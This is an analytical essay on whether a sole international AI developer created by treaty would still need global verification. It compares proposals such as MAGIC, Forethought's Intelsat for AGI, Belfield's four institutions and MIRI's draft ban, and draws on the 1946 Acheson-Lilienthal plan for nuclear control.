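# Whether an exclusive international AI developer still needs worldwide verification

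## What a sole developer is and what verification has to find

An international AI developer is a proposed organisation that governments would found by treaty to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems on their joint behalf. A sole developer is the boldest version of this idea, in which the members forbid everyone else to build such systems, including their own companies and armies. The main alternative is an international inspectorate, or verifier, which would check that states and companies keep agreed rules on AI and would build no advanced systems itself. Neither body exists. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a trade-press summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for some kind of international AI agency.

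Supporters of a sole developer mainly hope it would provide more time. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought, argues that even a short monopoly is valuable because it lets the developer slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a person can do, and more cheaply. Sceptics think a monopoly would not reduce the need for inspection. A ban on other developers is worth little unless someone catches those who break it, so the new body would have to do all the work of an inspectorate as well as build AI. Whether they are right depends on how developers make AI systems and what traces that work leaves.

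### Training, use and chips

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good weights. In the first long phase, called pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later phases, together called post-training, the developer uses more specialised material or rewards the model for solving tasks. All of this is arithmetic, and developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) spread it over great numbers of specialised chips in data centers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count an AI project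 as large-scale if it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and note that by early 2025 frontier projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the chips perform, meaning single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, working at 40% of full speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory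 Board, a panel of independent scientists, reports that the figure for frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade.

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a training run is forbidden or needs permission. Proposals differ widely on where to set it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis suggested 10^24 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Forethought's draft treaty sets it at 10^27, a thousand times higher. With the chips in the example above, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 chips for the same 100 days, or the original 10,000 for almost eight years. The threshold counts total operations regardless of speed, so a cheater can use fewer chips for longer. This matters for detection because a smaller cluster is easier to hide.

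Rules can be built around chips because chips are physical objects, whereas the algorithms and data a developer also needs are files that anyone can copy, send abroad or steal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that large collections of chips are detectable, that governments can withhold them, that their output is measurable, and that a single company, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to counting electricity, which AI data centers also use in large amounts, because power has countless other uses and accounting for all of them would mean prying into far more of a country's economy.

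FLOP are still only a proxy for what the finished system can do, which is what people worry about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart write that an international body might ideally approve a project based on a safety case, meaning a developer's reasoned argument that its system will do no serious harm. They use a threshold for pre-training compute instead because the science of AI safety is too immature for that. Such a threshold omits post-training unless the drafters add it, and it allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. Suppose that better methods halve the arithmetic needed for a given ability every year. A system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^26 in three years and fall well under an unchanged limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time to keep it meaningful, but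 with each reduction inspectors would have to cover more clusters, including smaller ones. Governments could also restrict research into better methods directly, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is an attempt to work out how they could check compliance.

Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training one because the weights stay fixed and the chips only compute answers. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compared a training cost then on the order of 100 million dollars with as little as a few cents for a single use, and concluded that many more actors can operate an advanced system than can create one. But a company that answers millions of users at once also fills data centers with thousands of chips, and these may be the same chips it uses for training.

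Most proposed rules forbid certain training but allow existing models to stay in service. Under the restrictions in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, for example, companies would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models. A huge data center that uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat is therefore not proof of a violation. Someone has to do a workload check, which means finding out what a known set of chips is doing. Baker and colleagues warn that determining a data center's use is much harder than locating it.

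### The two mandates

Scher and Thiergart define verification as the processes and tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically because they would expose a violation. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative add that an ideal scheme does this while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Punishing or stopping a violator is a separate task. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear field divides the work in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with nuclear material and reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond.

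The IAEA is also the usual model for an AI verifier. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an agency that might monitor the world's chip supply, or every training run above a threshold, and would have the authority to make states and firms comply, but would not build AI itself.

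A verifier could check compliance with a licensing system, in which companies may train above the threshold if they meet conditions, or with a flat ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of such a ban. It would postpone the development of AI far beyond human ability, potentially for decades, and no international body would build such systems in the meantime.

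A sole developer is allowed to develop advanced AI while everyone else is prohibited from doing so. In the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI, and its signatories would impose a moratorium on all other such development. Wasil and colleagues mention the same arrangement, describing it as a joint project outside which this work is illegal. The dispute about verification concerns the prohibition. An international laboratory that simply competed with private companies would not have to police them.

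### Known sites, hidden sites and possible violators

Wasil and colleagues sort the things a verifier must find into two kinds, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centers. The division reflects the difference between declared compute, meaning chips and data centers whose existence and location the monitoring body knows, and undeclared compute, which someone is hiding from it. At a declared site, inspectors know where to go and have a right of entry if the agreement provides for it. They need to learn what the chips are doing, and an operator can deceive them by misdescribing a run or leaving it out of its reports. Inspectors looking for undeclared compute must first discover that it exists. Once they find a large secret cluster, they hardly need to know what it was running, because hiding it is already a violation under most rules.

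Baker and colleagues conclude from this that the weakest check sets the strength of the whole system, because a careful cheat takes the route with the smallest chance of discovery. This affects how much verification a monopoly could make unnecessary. If inspectors would catch nine in ten forbidden runs at known sites but only four in ten hidden clusters, the cheat builds a hidden cluster. Better inspection of known sites would then add nothing to deterrence, and relaxing it modestly would not weaken deterrence as long as cheating there remained more likely to be discovered than a hidden cluster. The researchers acknowledge that this rule of thumb does not cover a violator who combines a little unreported use of declared chips with a small undeclared cluster. They suggest a safety margin, for example limiting each category to half the overall threshold.

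Verification must also find violations in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before a state gains any meaningful advantage from its violation. Detection time must therefore be shorter than breakout time. Breakout time is how long a secret project needs from its start to reach a forbidden capability, and detection time is how long it takes, from the same start, for others to get convincing evidence.

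Such a project might be run by a member government, a company or a non-member state. Member governments owe the monitoring body access and reports, but they are also the best equipped to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on defeating the checks. Companies are easier to hold to the rules because they are subject to some state's laws. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that cloud providers, which rent computing power to most AI companies, already track the size of their customers' training runs, so a government could order them to block runs above a limit. Non-member states owe the monitoring body nothing, so others must watch them largely through methods that need no permission, such as satellite images, customs records and informants. These categories can overlap, since a company may rent chips in a non-member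 state, and a government may be behind what looks like a corporate violation.

### The claim in two parts

The claim that a monopoly still needs worldwide verification combines two propositions. The detection proposition is that the exclusive right to build is real only if others can detect those who violate it. The burden proposition is that the sole developer must therefore do all the work of a verifier as well as build. The word "therefore" suggests that anyone who accepts the first proposition must also accept the second.

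There is a good case for the detection proposition. A treaty that makes one body the only lawful developer does not by itself stop others from developing AI illegally. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who think an international monopoly deserves serious consideration, expect states to ask whether a rival could cheat before they entrust any part of their security to such a monopoly. They describe one exception. If large projects keep enough of an advantage over small ones, an international body with pooled resources might pull so far ahead that nobody would find it worthwhile to compete, and much less policing would be needed. Even then, others could still build less capable systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even a modest system could help a rogue group make biological weapons, a lead would not be enough and some form of global verification would be necessary.

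An imaginary case shows how the detection proposition can be true and the burden proposition false. Five states have joined an agreement and declared twenty large data centers, and one of the five is secretly running a twenty-first. The verifier in charge has licensed four companies to train above the threshold, on condition that their models cannot automate AI research. The *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reduces verification to knowing where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. In this case, inspectors must search for the hidden site, check the workloads at the twenty declared ones, and test whether the four companies' models meet the condition.

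Suppose a sole developer takes the verifier's place and the licences are cancelled. The search for sites is as necessary as before, because if nobody finds the twenty-first site in time, its owner trains a rival system and ends the monopoly, as in the detection proposition. Known sites must still be checked for forbidden training. But there are no licensed models left to test, because any outside run above the threshold is now illegal, whatever its purpose. The sole developer therefore has one task fewer than the verifier had. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue in general terms that a monopoly might still have to track chips, but would not need to supervise states' training runs closely enough to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones.

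A flat ban would save the same work without an international developer, however, because the verifier would have no licensed models to test. Exceptions to a ban can also bring the testing back. Forethought's draft would let members train above 10^27 FLOP with the project's approval, under oversight to confirm that the resulting model cannot meaningfully automate AI research, which would require testing.

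## What existing proposals for a sole developer ask to be monitored

Proposals for a sole developer tend to describe the laboratory at length but cover the ban on development elsewhere only briefly. Their monitoring clauses are a few sentences each, and some of the most important ones are in footnotes.

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the MAGIC consortium in 2023 partly to make oversight during training possible. They argue that testing a finished system comes too late, because a system can improve rapidly during training. They think overseers would need to watch constantly and be able to abort a run, which would mean moving all such work into one facility and stopping it everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, supports the ban for a further reason, that a worldwide cap on training compute would let the consortium's researchers work without getting drawn into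 a race.

Forethought calls its proposal Intelsat for AGI, after the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, its four closest intelligence partners (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that are important for making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

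*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states and secret projects from undermining the rules. One of these institutions would be a joint developer called GUARD, and a separate body would do the monitoring.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could support one another. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, an International AI Agency would monitor how well they did so, and an agreement on chips would keep advanced hardware away from states that refused to take part. The fourth institution, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, would develop AI itself. It would be a sole developer only in a loose sense, because the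 other three institutions assume that companies keep training models under supervision. But Belfield's plan ends with the partnership absorbing the remaining projects and then seeking agreements with adversaries.

### How much training to forbid

In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest refining MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP into two limits. Runs above the lower limit would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by national authorities, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. Belfield's figure is 10^26 FLOP and Forethought's is 10^27. By 2024, 10^26 had become a common trigger for extra government scrutiny, though not for a ban.

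The lower the compute cap, the more organisations someone has to monitor. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 of the chips from the earlier example, each roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, for 100 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft ban from MIRI, prices 16 H100s at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so 290 would cost around 9 million dollars. The chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP in the same 100 days would cost around 9 billion. Thousands of companies and universities could raise 9 million dollars, but very few could raise 9 billion. MAGIC's cap was strict even when it was new, since OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, twenty times the cap.

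The proposals also move their limits in opposite directions. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a handful of frontier systems, whereas MAGIC's would fall as algorithms improve. A regulator who wants to examine only the newest systems can stop tracking last year's, but a ban must still cover them. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, an ability that takes a 290-chip run today would take an 11-chip run in three years.

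Two of the proposals forbid things that counting FLOP cannot reveal. Under Forethought's proposal, approved models must not be able to automate AI research. *A Narrow Path* would bar AI systems found by mathematical optimisation, which include today's language models, from improving other AI systems. A small model running experiments on a modest cluster could break that rule. An inspector would have to know what the models and chips were doing as well as how many chips there were.

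### Whether cloud providers already do the monitoring

Hausenloy and colleagues write that cloud providers already track the size of training runs, so an order to block those above the cap would need no additional domestic monitoring mechanisms.

A provider has records of how many chips each customer rents, of what kind and for how long, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. Someone who rents 100 chips as fast as the H100 for 100 days cannot exceed 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, even if every chip runs at full speed throughout. The provider can clear that customer without inspecting the work.

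Rental records are much less useful for large customers. A company with 5,000 rented chips gets the same invoice for training as for inference, so the provider still needs a workload check. A customer can also divide a run by training for a month with one provider, then copying the partly trained weights to another and continuing there. Each provider then sees a run below the cap, so someone would have to pool the records of all providers in every member state to find the total.

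The biggest developers are harder to monitor because several of them own the data centers they use. Belfield expects rising costs to rule out frontier training for almost every company except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, their AI partners, and their Chinese equivalents. Alphabet both rents out computing power and trains frontier models on its own machines. An order to cloud providers to block large runs would require Alphabet to police itself, and other governments would have no reason to trust its claim that it had complied.

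Belfield's own list of what a government would need to rule out secret runs on its territory is considerably longer. Companies would report their large data centers and any large jobs they ran for foreign customers. Auditors would receive continuing, anonymised usage reports from the largest sites. They might also send randomly chosen chips cryptographic challenges, which are small computing puzzles. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the content of the work. In time, inspectors might visit to check the chips for tampering and compare what they found with the reports.

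Hausenloy and colleagues ask for more monitoring than their claim suggests. The audits of runs below the prohibited level would be new, and in another footnote they suggest requiring data centers to disclose large runs so that an international regime can audit them. Their claim therefore holds only for a company that rents all its chips from one independent provider in a member state whose government enforces the rule honestly.

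### Who checks the members

Even a perfect domestic block would reassure only the government that ran it. Under the MAGIC proposal, the consortium would develop the AI, and the signatories would be responsible for verifying one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", in which inspectors would examine hardware, possibly with physical access to data centers, and test finished models. They also think that an auditing body like the IAEA could complement the consortium, and that a monitoring agency would become necessary once better algorithms made the compute cap less reliable.

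Belfield would have the International AI Agency set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The agency would monitor particular companies and computing clusters, whereas an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions. It would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and move on to remote cryptographic checks. Inspectors would visit data centers last, to see whether anyone had interfered with the remote monitoring, and could limit their visits to randomly chosen racks. Belfield accepts that this may take years, as the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding.

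Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has described a similar division of labour in interviews, with a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a monitor modelled on the IAEA. His remarks do not set a threshold or inspection rules. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him at Davos in January 2026, saying he thought he would support a pause if all the other companies agreed to one, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near. By July, he was pressing for a body that would check AI but not build it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports the plan, and The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* adds that the body would have the power to pause development. Its weak point is its membership. ITPro's *Google DeepMind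 boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would heed an American standards body. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that Hassabis himself told Axios in February 2025 that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them.

Forethought's draft is the only one of these texts that puts the developer in charge of monitoring. The project would oversee the training runs it approves, but the draft does not say who would look for members that train without applying for approval. Enforcement would be a major decision requiring two-thirds of the votes, and the draft names no inspectors to give voters evidence.

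### States that stay outside

MAGIC's members would impose controls on exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that had not signed and to signatories that broke the rules. These controls would work only if members knew where the chips went. Hausenloy and colleagues note that in 2023 most commercial buyers worldwide could buy advanced AI chips that nobody then tracked. They suggest closer monitoring of the supply chain and a "chip directory", and describe both as necessary for the moratorium to last. So a policy aimed at non-members would also give companies inside member states a new reporting duty, in addition to the one for training runs.

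Belfield proposes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identity and require sellers and resellers to report every transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which gives every company in the chain a reason to watch its customers. Auditors could check a random sample of chips, since a cluster fit for frontier training needs so many that the sample would probably reveal some of the missing ones. States that the International AI Agency had not found compliant could not import the chips in large quantities. Belfield expects this restriction to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile.

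Forethought's proposal relies more on rewards. A non-member "in good standing" would receive a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. To qualify, it must "verifiably" not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without permission, and must not have attacked member states by cyber or other means. Countries that don't qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

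"Verifiably" puts the burden of proof on the non-member, and how hard that proof is varies enormously. A state that owns a few thousand chips can meet the condition with sales and customs records. A state with its own chip industry and hundreds of thousands of chips would have to account for them and let someone see what its data centers were doing, which is roughly what an arms control treaty would require of it. It would also have to trust the project's members, because whether a non-member is in good standing is another major decision for them. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block a finding by itself, and with the other founders' 15% it would just pass two-thirds. China, which Forethought invites to join but does not expect as a founder, might reasonably regard such a vote as political.

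### A ban without a developer, and a developer without a ban

All of these proposals combine a sole developer with limits on everyone else, so they cannot show which of the two creates the need for monitoring. Two other texts separate the developer from the limits.

MIRI's draft agreement would limit AI development without creating a sole developer. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that widely available models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, already exceed. A coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips, the coalition would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the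 monitored chips. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which coalition members would verify by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. States outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions, and ultimately action to disrupt their projects.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint developer without a ban on others. It urges "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and industries but too little computing power to keep up alone, to build frontier models together. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The partners would pool chips, data and talent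 to avoid depending on American or Chinese systems. The blueprint sets no limit on what anyone else may train, so a company in California that trained a larger model would be a stronger competitor but would break no rule. According to the blueprint, the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to give its members bargaining power and assured access to AI, so it has no reason to search for rival projects.

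| Proposal | Who may train above the limit | Threshold | Who monitors | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium only | 10^24 FLOP, falling over time | Cloud providers block runs; signatories verify one another | Export controls on chips, designs and chipmaking equipment |
| Intelsat for AGI, Forethought | The project, and members with its approval | 10^27 FLOP, which the project may change | The project oversees approved runs; no body named to find others | Benefits if verifiably below the limit; otherwise no AI-related trade |
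| Four institutions, Belfield | Supervised companies and a US-led partnership | 10^26 FLOP for scrutiny, rising over time | National regulators and an international agency | No large imports of advanced chips without compliance |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Nobody | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22 | The coalition, with independent checks by the United States and China | Export controls, sanctions, disruption as a last resort |
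| Multinational partnership, Abecassis and colleagues | Anyone | None | Nobody | No restrictions |

The proposal with the most monitoring would build no AI, and the only one without monitoring of outsiders would build frontier models. This supports the detection proposition that the need to monitor others comes from excluding them, not from running a joint laboratory. But exclusivity is only one source of that need. Belfield's proposal lets companies keep training with permission, and someone still has to find those that train without it. Any enforceable limit on other people's training has to be verified, and a monopoly is a particularly strict limit.

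The five proposals differ in more than these two respects, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. MIRI's draft needs so much monitoring partly because its threshold is low and it covers research. The bridge powers avoid the need for such monitoring by giving up the main benefit of a monopoly, the freedom to slow down. A partnership that wanted that freedom would need either a very large lead or the same limits on others, which would require the same checks.

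The proposals give less support to the burden proposition, at least as a claim about what the developer itself must do. MAGIC's signatories would verify one another, *A Narrow Path* and Belfield propose separate monitoring bodies, and only Forethought's project would both build and supervise. Combining the two jobs has a precedent in the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 for nuclear energy, but it isn't required. Even with a separate monitor, member states would still pay for the inspectors and open their data centers to them. Building AI mostly adds a need to monitor the project itself. Forethought, for example, would give all founding members kill switches in case the United States tried to seize the data centers on its soil.

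MIRI's draft lists the creation of a globally monitored AI development project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting its restrictions. If governments followed that route, the chip registers and inspectors would be operating for years before the sole developer existed, and its founders would inherit a verification system that others had already built and paid for.

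## The 1946 case that international ownership makes cheating easier to detect

In 1946, a group of American advisers on atomic energy concluded that inspection would fail as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. They said an international body should own those plants so that much lighter inspection could succeed. If the same reasoning holds for AI, the burden proposition is false, because a body with a monopoly would take on building AI but could police everyone else more easily.

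### Why the advisers gave up on inspection

In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, prepared the American government's position, with technical advice from a board of consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential scientist. Their work, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out that March.

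An atomic bomb needs one of a few materials. Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion. A separation plant can concentrate the uranium-235 for a bomb. Alternatively, a reactor, then called a pile, can turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which a chemical plant extracts from the used fuel. Reactors can also turn thorium into bomb material. Every route starts at a mine, as does the fuel for nuclear power stations. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), production for peace and production for war are identical until a very late stage.

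The consultants first tried to design an inspection system that would provide security. They considered, for example, a treaty that let nations run piles for heat and power but forbade them to make bombs with the plutonium that every pile would produce. Inspectors would have to satisfy the world that no plutonium was being diverted from plants whose operators might want to divert it, and each government would suspect its rivals of cheating. The consultants thought such a ban would encourage evasion and that no inspection system could give reasonable security against it.

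*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also requires any alternative to provide danger signals that are unambiguous and come early enough for other nations to act. The same requirement applies to AI, where detection time must be shorter than breakout time. Inspecting lawful national piles does badly on both counts. The evidence is a discrepancy in the accounts, which might have an innocent explanation, and by the time it appears the missing plutonium may be days away from being a weapon.

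### What ownership was supposed to change

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would take over every activity they considered "intrinsically dangerous". It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, operate the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still run small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually operate power reactors, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would "denature" this fuel, altering its composition so that nobody could use it in a bomb without further processing in a large plant. It would have a monopoly on producing nuclear fuel but not on using it, much as many AI proposals would restrict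 training while letting others run finished models.

The consultants had four reasons for thinking that cheating would be easier to detect under international ownership, the most famous of which is legal. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to find out what happens to the ore, but if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is illegal and opening one is a "red light" in itself. Inspectors would still have to find an illegal mine, but they would not have to prove what it was for. The same goes for piles and separation plants.

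A ban on uranium mining would make violations just as easy to recognize. International ownership was attractive because governments wanted electricity and medical materials, which the Authority could supply while everyone else's mines remained illegal. An international monopoly can therefore make violations as clear as a ban would, while still letting countries benefit from the technology.

The next reason was the size of a secret bomb project. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that inspecting a nation's whole industry would be "an unbearable burden", and that camouflage or a remote location could make a single illegal plant much harder to find. But a cheat would need a mine, a refinery, a separation plant or reactor, and more, and the consultants thought nobody could hide the whole effort. The American wartime project gives an idea of the scale. According to the UN Atomic Energy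 Commission, it had received 1.95 billion dollars by June 1945 and had 125,000 construction workers at its peak. One separation plant was a four-storey building half a mile long, and the reactor site at Hanford covered 600 square miles. A cheat would need less, because the Americans pursued several methods at once, in a hurry, without knowing which would work.

International ownership strengthens this argument because a cheat must build the whole chain in secret. Suppose a secret programme has five stages, each with an independent 30% chance of discovery. The chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If nations may run their own mines and reactors, a cheat can do the early stages openly, divert some of the output, and hide only the last two stages. The chance of discovery then falls to 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. These numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent,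 since a government that hides one plant well will probably hide the others well too. But the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures.

The consultants also thought that an owner could build plants that were easy to inspect. The Authority would choose the site, the layout, the accounting system and the staff. It could leave an ore deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or prefer one method of separating uranium because it was easier to control. An outside inspectorate does not choose a plant's design, and the owner may have designed the plant to be hard to check.

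Lastly, the consultants feared that a body with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, because they doubted that good scientists would join or stay in an organisation that only inspected. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the consultants pointed out that a smaller method might be possible, and they wanted the Authority to be the first to know if someone found one. They considered development and inspection inseparable for atomic energy, but whether building AI would make people better at inspecting it is a separate question.

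### The inspection that remained

The consultants still kept some inspection in their plan, but expected to need it on a large scale only for raw materials. The Authority's geologists would survey the world continuously for uranium and thorium. The consultants hoped the Authority would need access to fewer places as surveys ruled out areas, but it would always keep the right to return to any region in light of new knowledge. Licences would give it access to the reactors that used its fuel, and its engineers would visit power reactors frequently, officially to give technical advice. The consultants thought these visits would reveal more than formal inspections.

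They also planned for suspicious places that the Authority had no right to enter. The Authority would present its evidence to an international body, perhaps the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. They acknowledged that this idea raised many unanswered questions.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also makes control of raw materials the first step and a condition for everything else. The Authority would therefore have to begin with the most intrusive part of its work, searching other countries' territory, years before it owned all the dangerous plants. The consultants hoped that quick control of the mines would make the more burdensome inspections unnecessary later, but they left the final decision until governments had seen how the transition went.

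The consultants accepted the risk that a government could seize the Authority's plants on its territory, a risk that an inspectorate doesn't have. They proposed to spread the plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing them, and argued that a seizure would at least be an obvious warning. That warning is less reassuring if the seized plant holds a stock of finished material. The UN Commission considered such a stock the most dangerous thing to lose, because the thief could quickly turn it into weapons in small workshops.

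### What the United Nations Commission found

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) notes in *The Quick and the Dead* that Baruch's version went beyond the consultants' by making punishment for violations automatic. The United States would give up its bombs once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

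Scientists on the twelve-nation Commission reported that they saw no technical reason why effective control should be impossible, but they did not consider whether it was politically possible. A committee then examined each stage of production, asking how inspectors could protect lawful plants and how they might find secret ones. Its December 1946 findings are more mixed than the consultants' case.

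| Stage | Safeguard considered adequate at declared sites | How visible a secret site would be |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and mills | Inspection with guards, independent weighing and testing | Large operations, hard to conceal |
| Refineries and metal plants | The same, plus the right to stop work and take stock | Look like ordinary chemical plants |
| Separation plants | Management by the international agency | Large or distinctive, with heavy use of electricity |
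| Large reactors | Licensing and supervision, in many cases management by the agency | Need shielding and often much cooling water; produce radioactive waste |
| Plutonium extraction plants | Management by the agency, except at small research reactors | Need shielding; produce radioactive waste |
| Bomb workshops | None, since nations could not make bombs | Almost impossible to detect |

The Commission disagreed with the consultants about lawful mines. It thought inspectors with unrestricted access could guard them well enough, and it did not regard international ownership of mines as mandatory.

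The Commission agreed with the consultants about separation and extraction plants because theft there would be hard to detect. Inspectors normally check a plant by comparing what goes in with what comes out. But nobody could accurately measure how much plutonium was in used fuel, and some was lost in processing, so an operator could pass off theft as ordinary loss. If a plant handled 100 kilograms of plutonium a year and could account for it only to within 6%, six kilograms, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, could disappear without inspectors being able to prove it. The Commission therefore proposed putting a manager inside the plant who reported to the international agency. It added that the agency should run such plants even if measurement improved, because the work was so dangerous.

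Finding secret plants would take much more than geologists. The Commission wanted inspectors to be able to travel freely, survey from the air and on the ground, and have direct access wherever they could show grounds for suspicion. They would compare aerial photographs taken at different times to spot new buildings, and use seismic instruments to detect blasting. Governments would report on their geology, their large mines, and any production of specialised equipment such as gas centrifuges, very pure graphite and heavy water. The Commission also thought they should ideally report large construction projects and large users of electricity. Inspectors would periodically visit mines for other minerals too, in case they were producing uranium or thorium as a by-product, unless the geology ruled that out.

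The Commission rejected routine inspection of all industry as impracticable. It relied mainly on strict control of lawful plants to prevent secret work, since a cheat would then have no supply of material. But it warned that a cheat might split a large plant into several smaller ones, although that would leave more sites to find.

Later reports worked out the powers in more detail. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists proposals in the second report, from September 1947, for routine aerial surveys of areas known to contain ore, spot surveys elsewhere, and warrants for searches of private or restricted places. Military reservations would not be exempt. Under this majority plan, the agency would have these powers in addition to owning, operating and managing the dangerous plants. The consultants had also asked for surveys and court-approved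 access, but as a limited supplement that they expected to shrink. Once officials had to specify how an agency would find a hidden plant, they proposed a search that covered whole countries.

### The Soviet position and the failure of the plan

On 19 June 1946, Andrei Gromyko answered Baruch with a Soviet proposal to prohibit atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. In June 1947 the Soviet Union added a plan for control. Nations would keep their own plants, and an international commission within the framework of the Security Council would inspect them periodically and investigate suspected violations. The other members saw this as the arrangement that the consultants had already examined and rejected.

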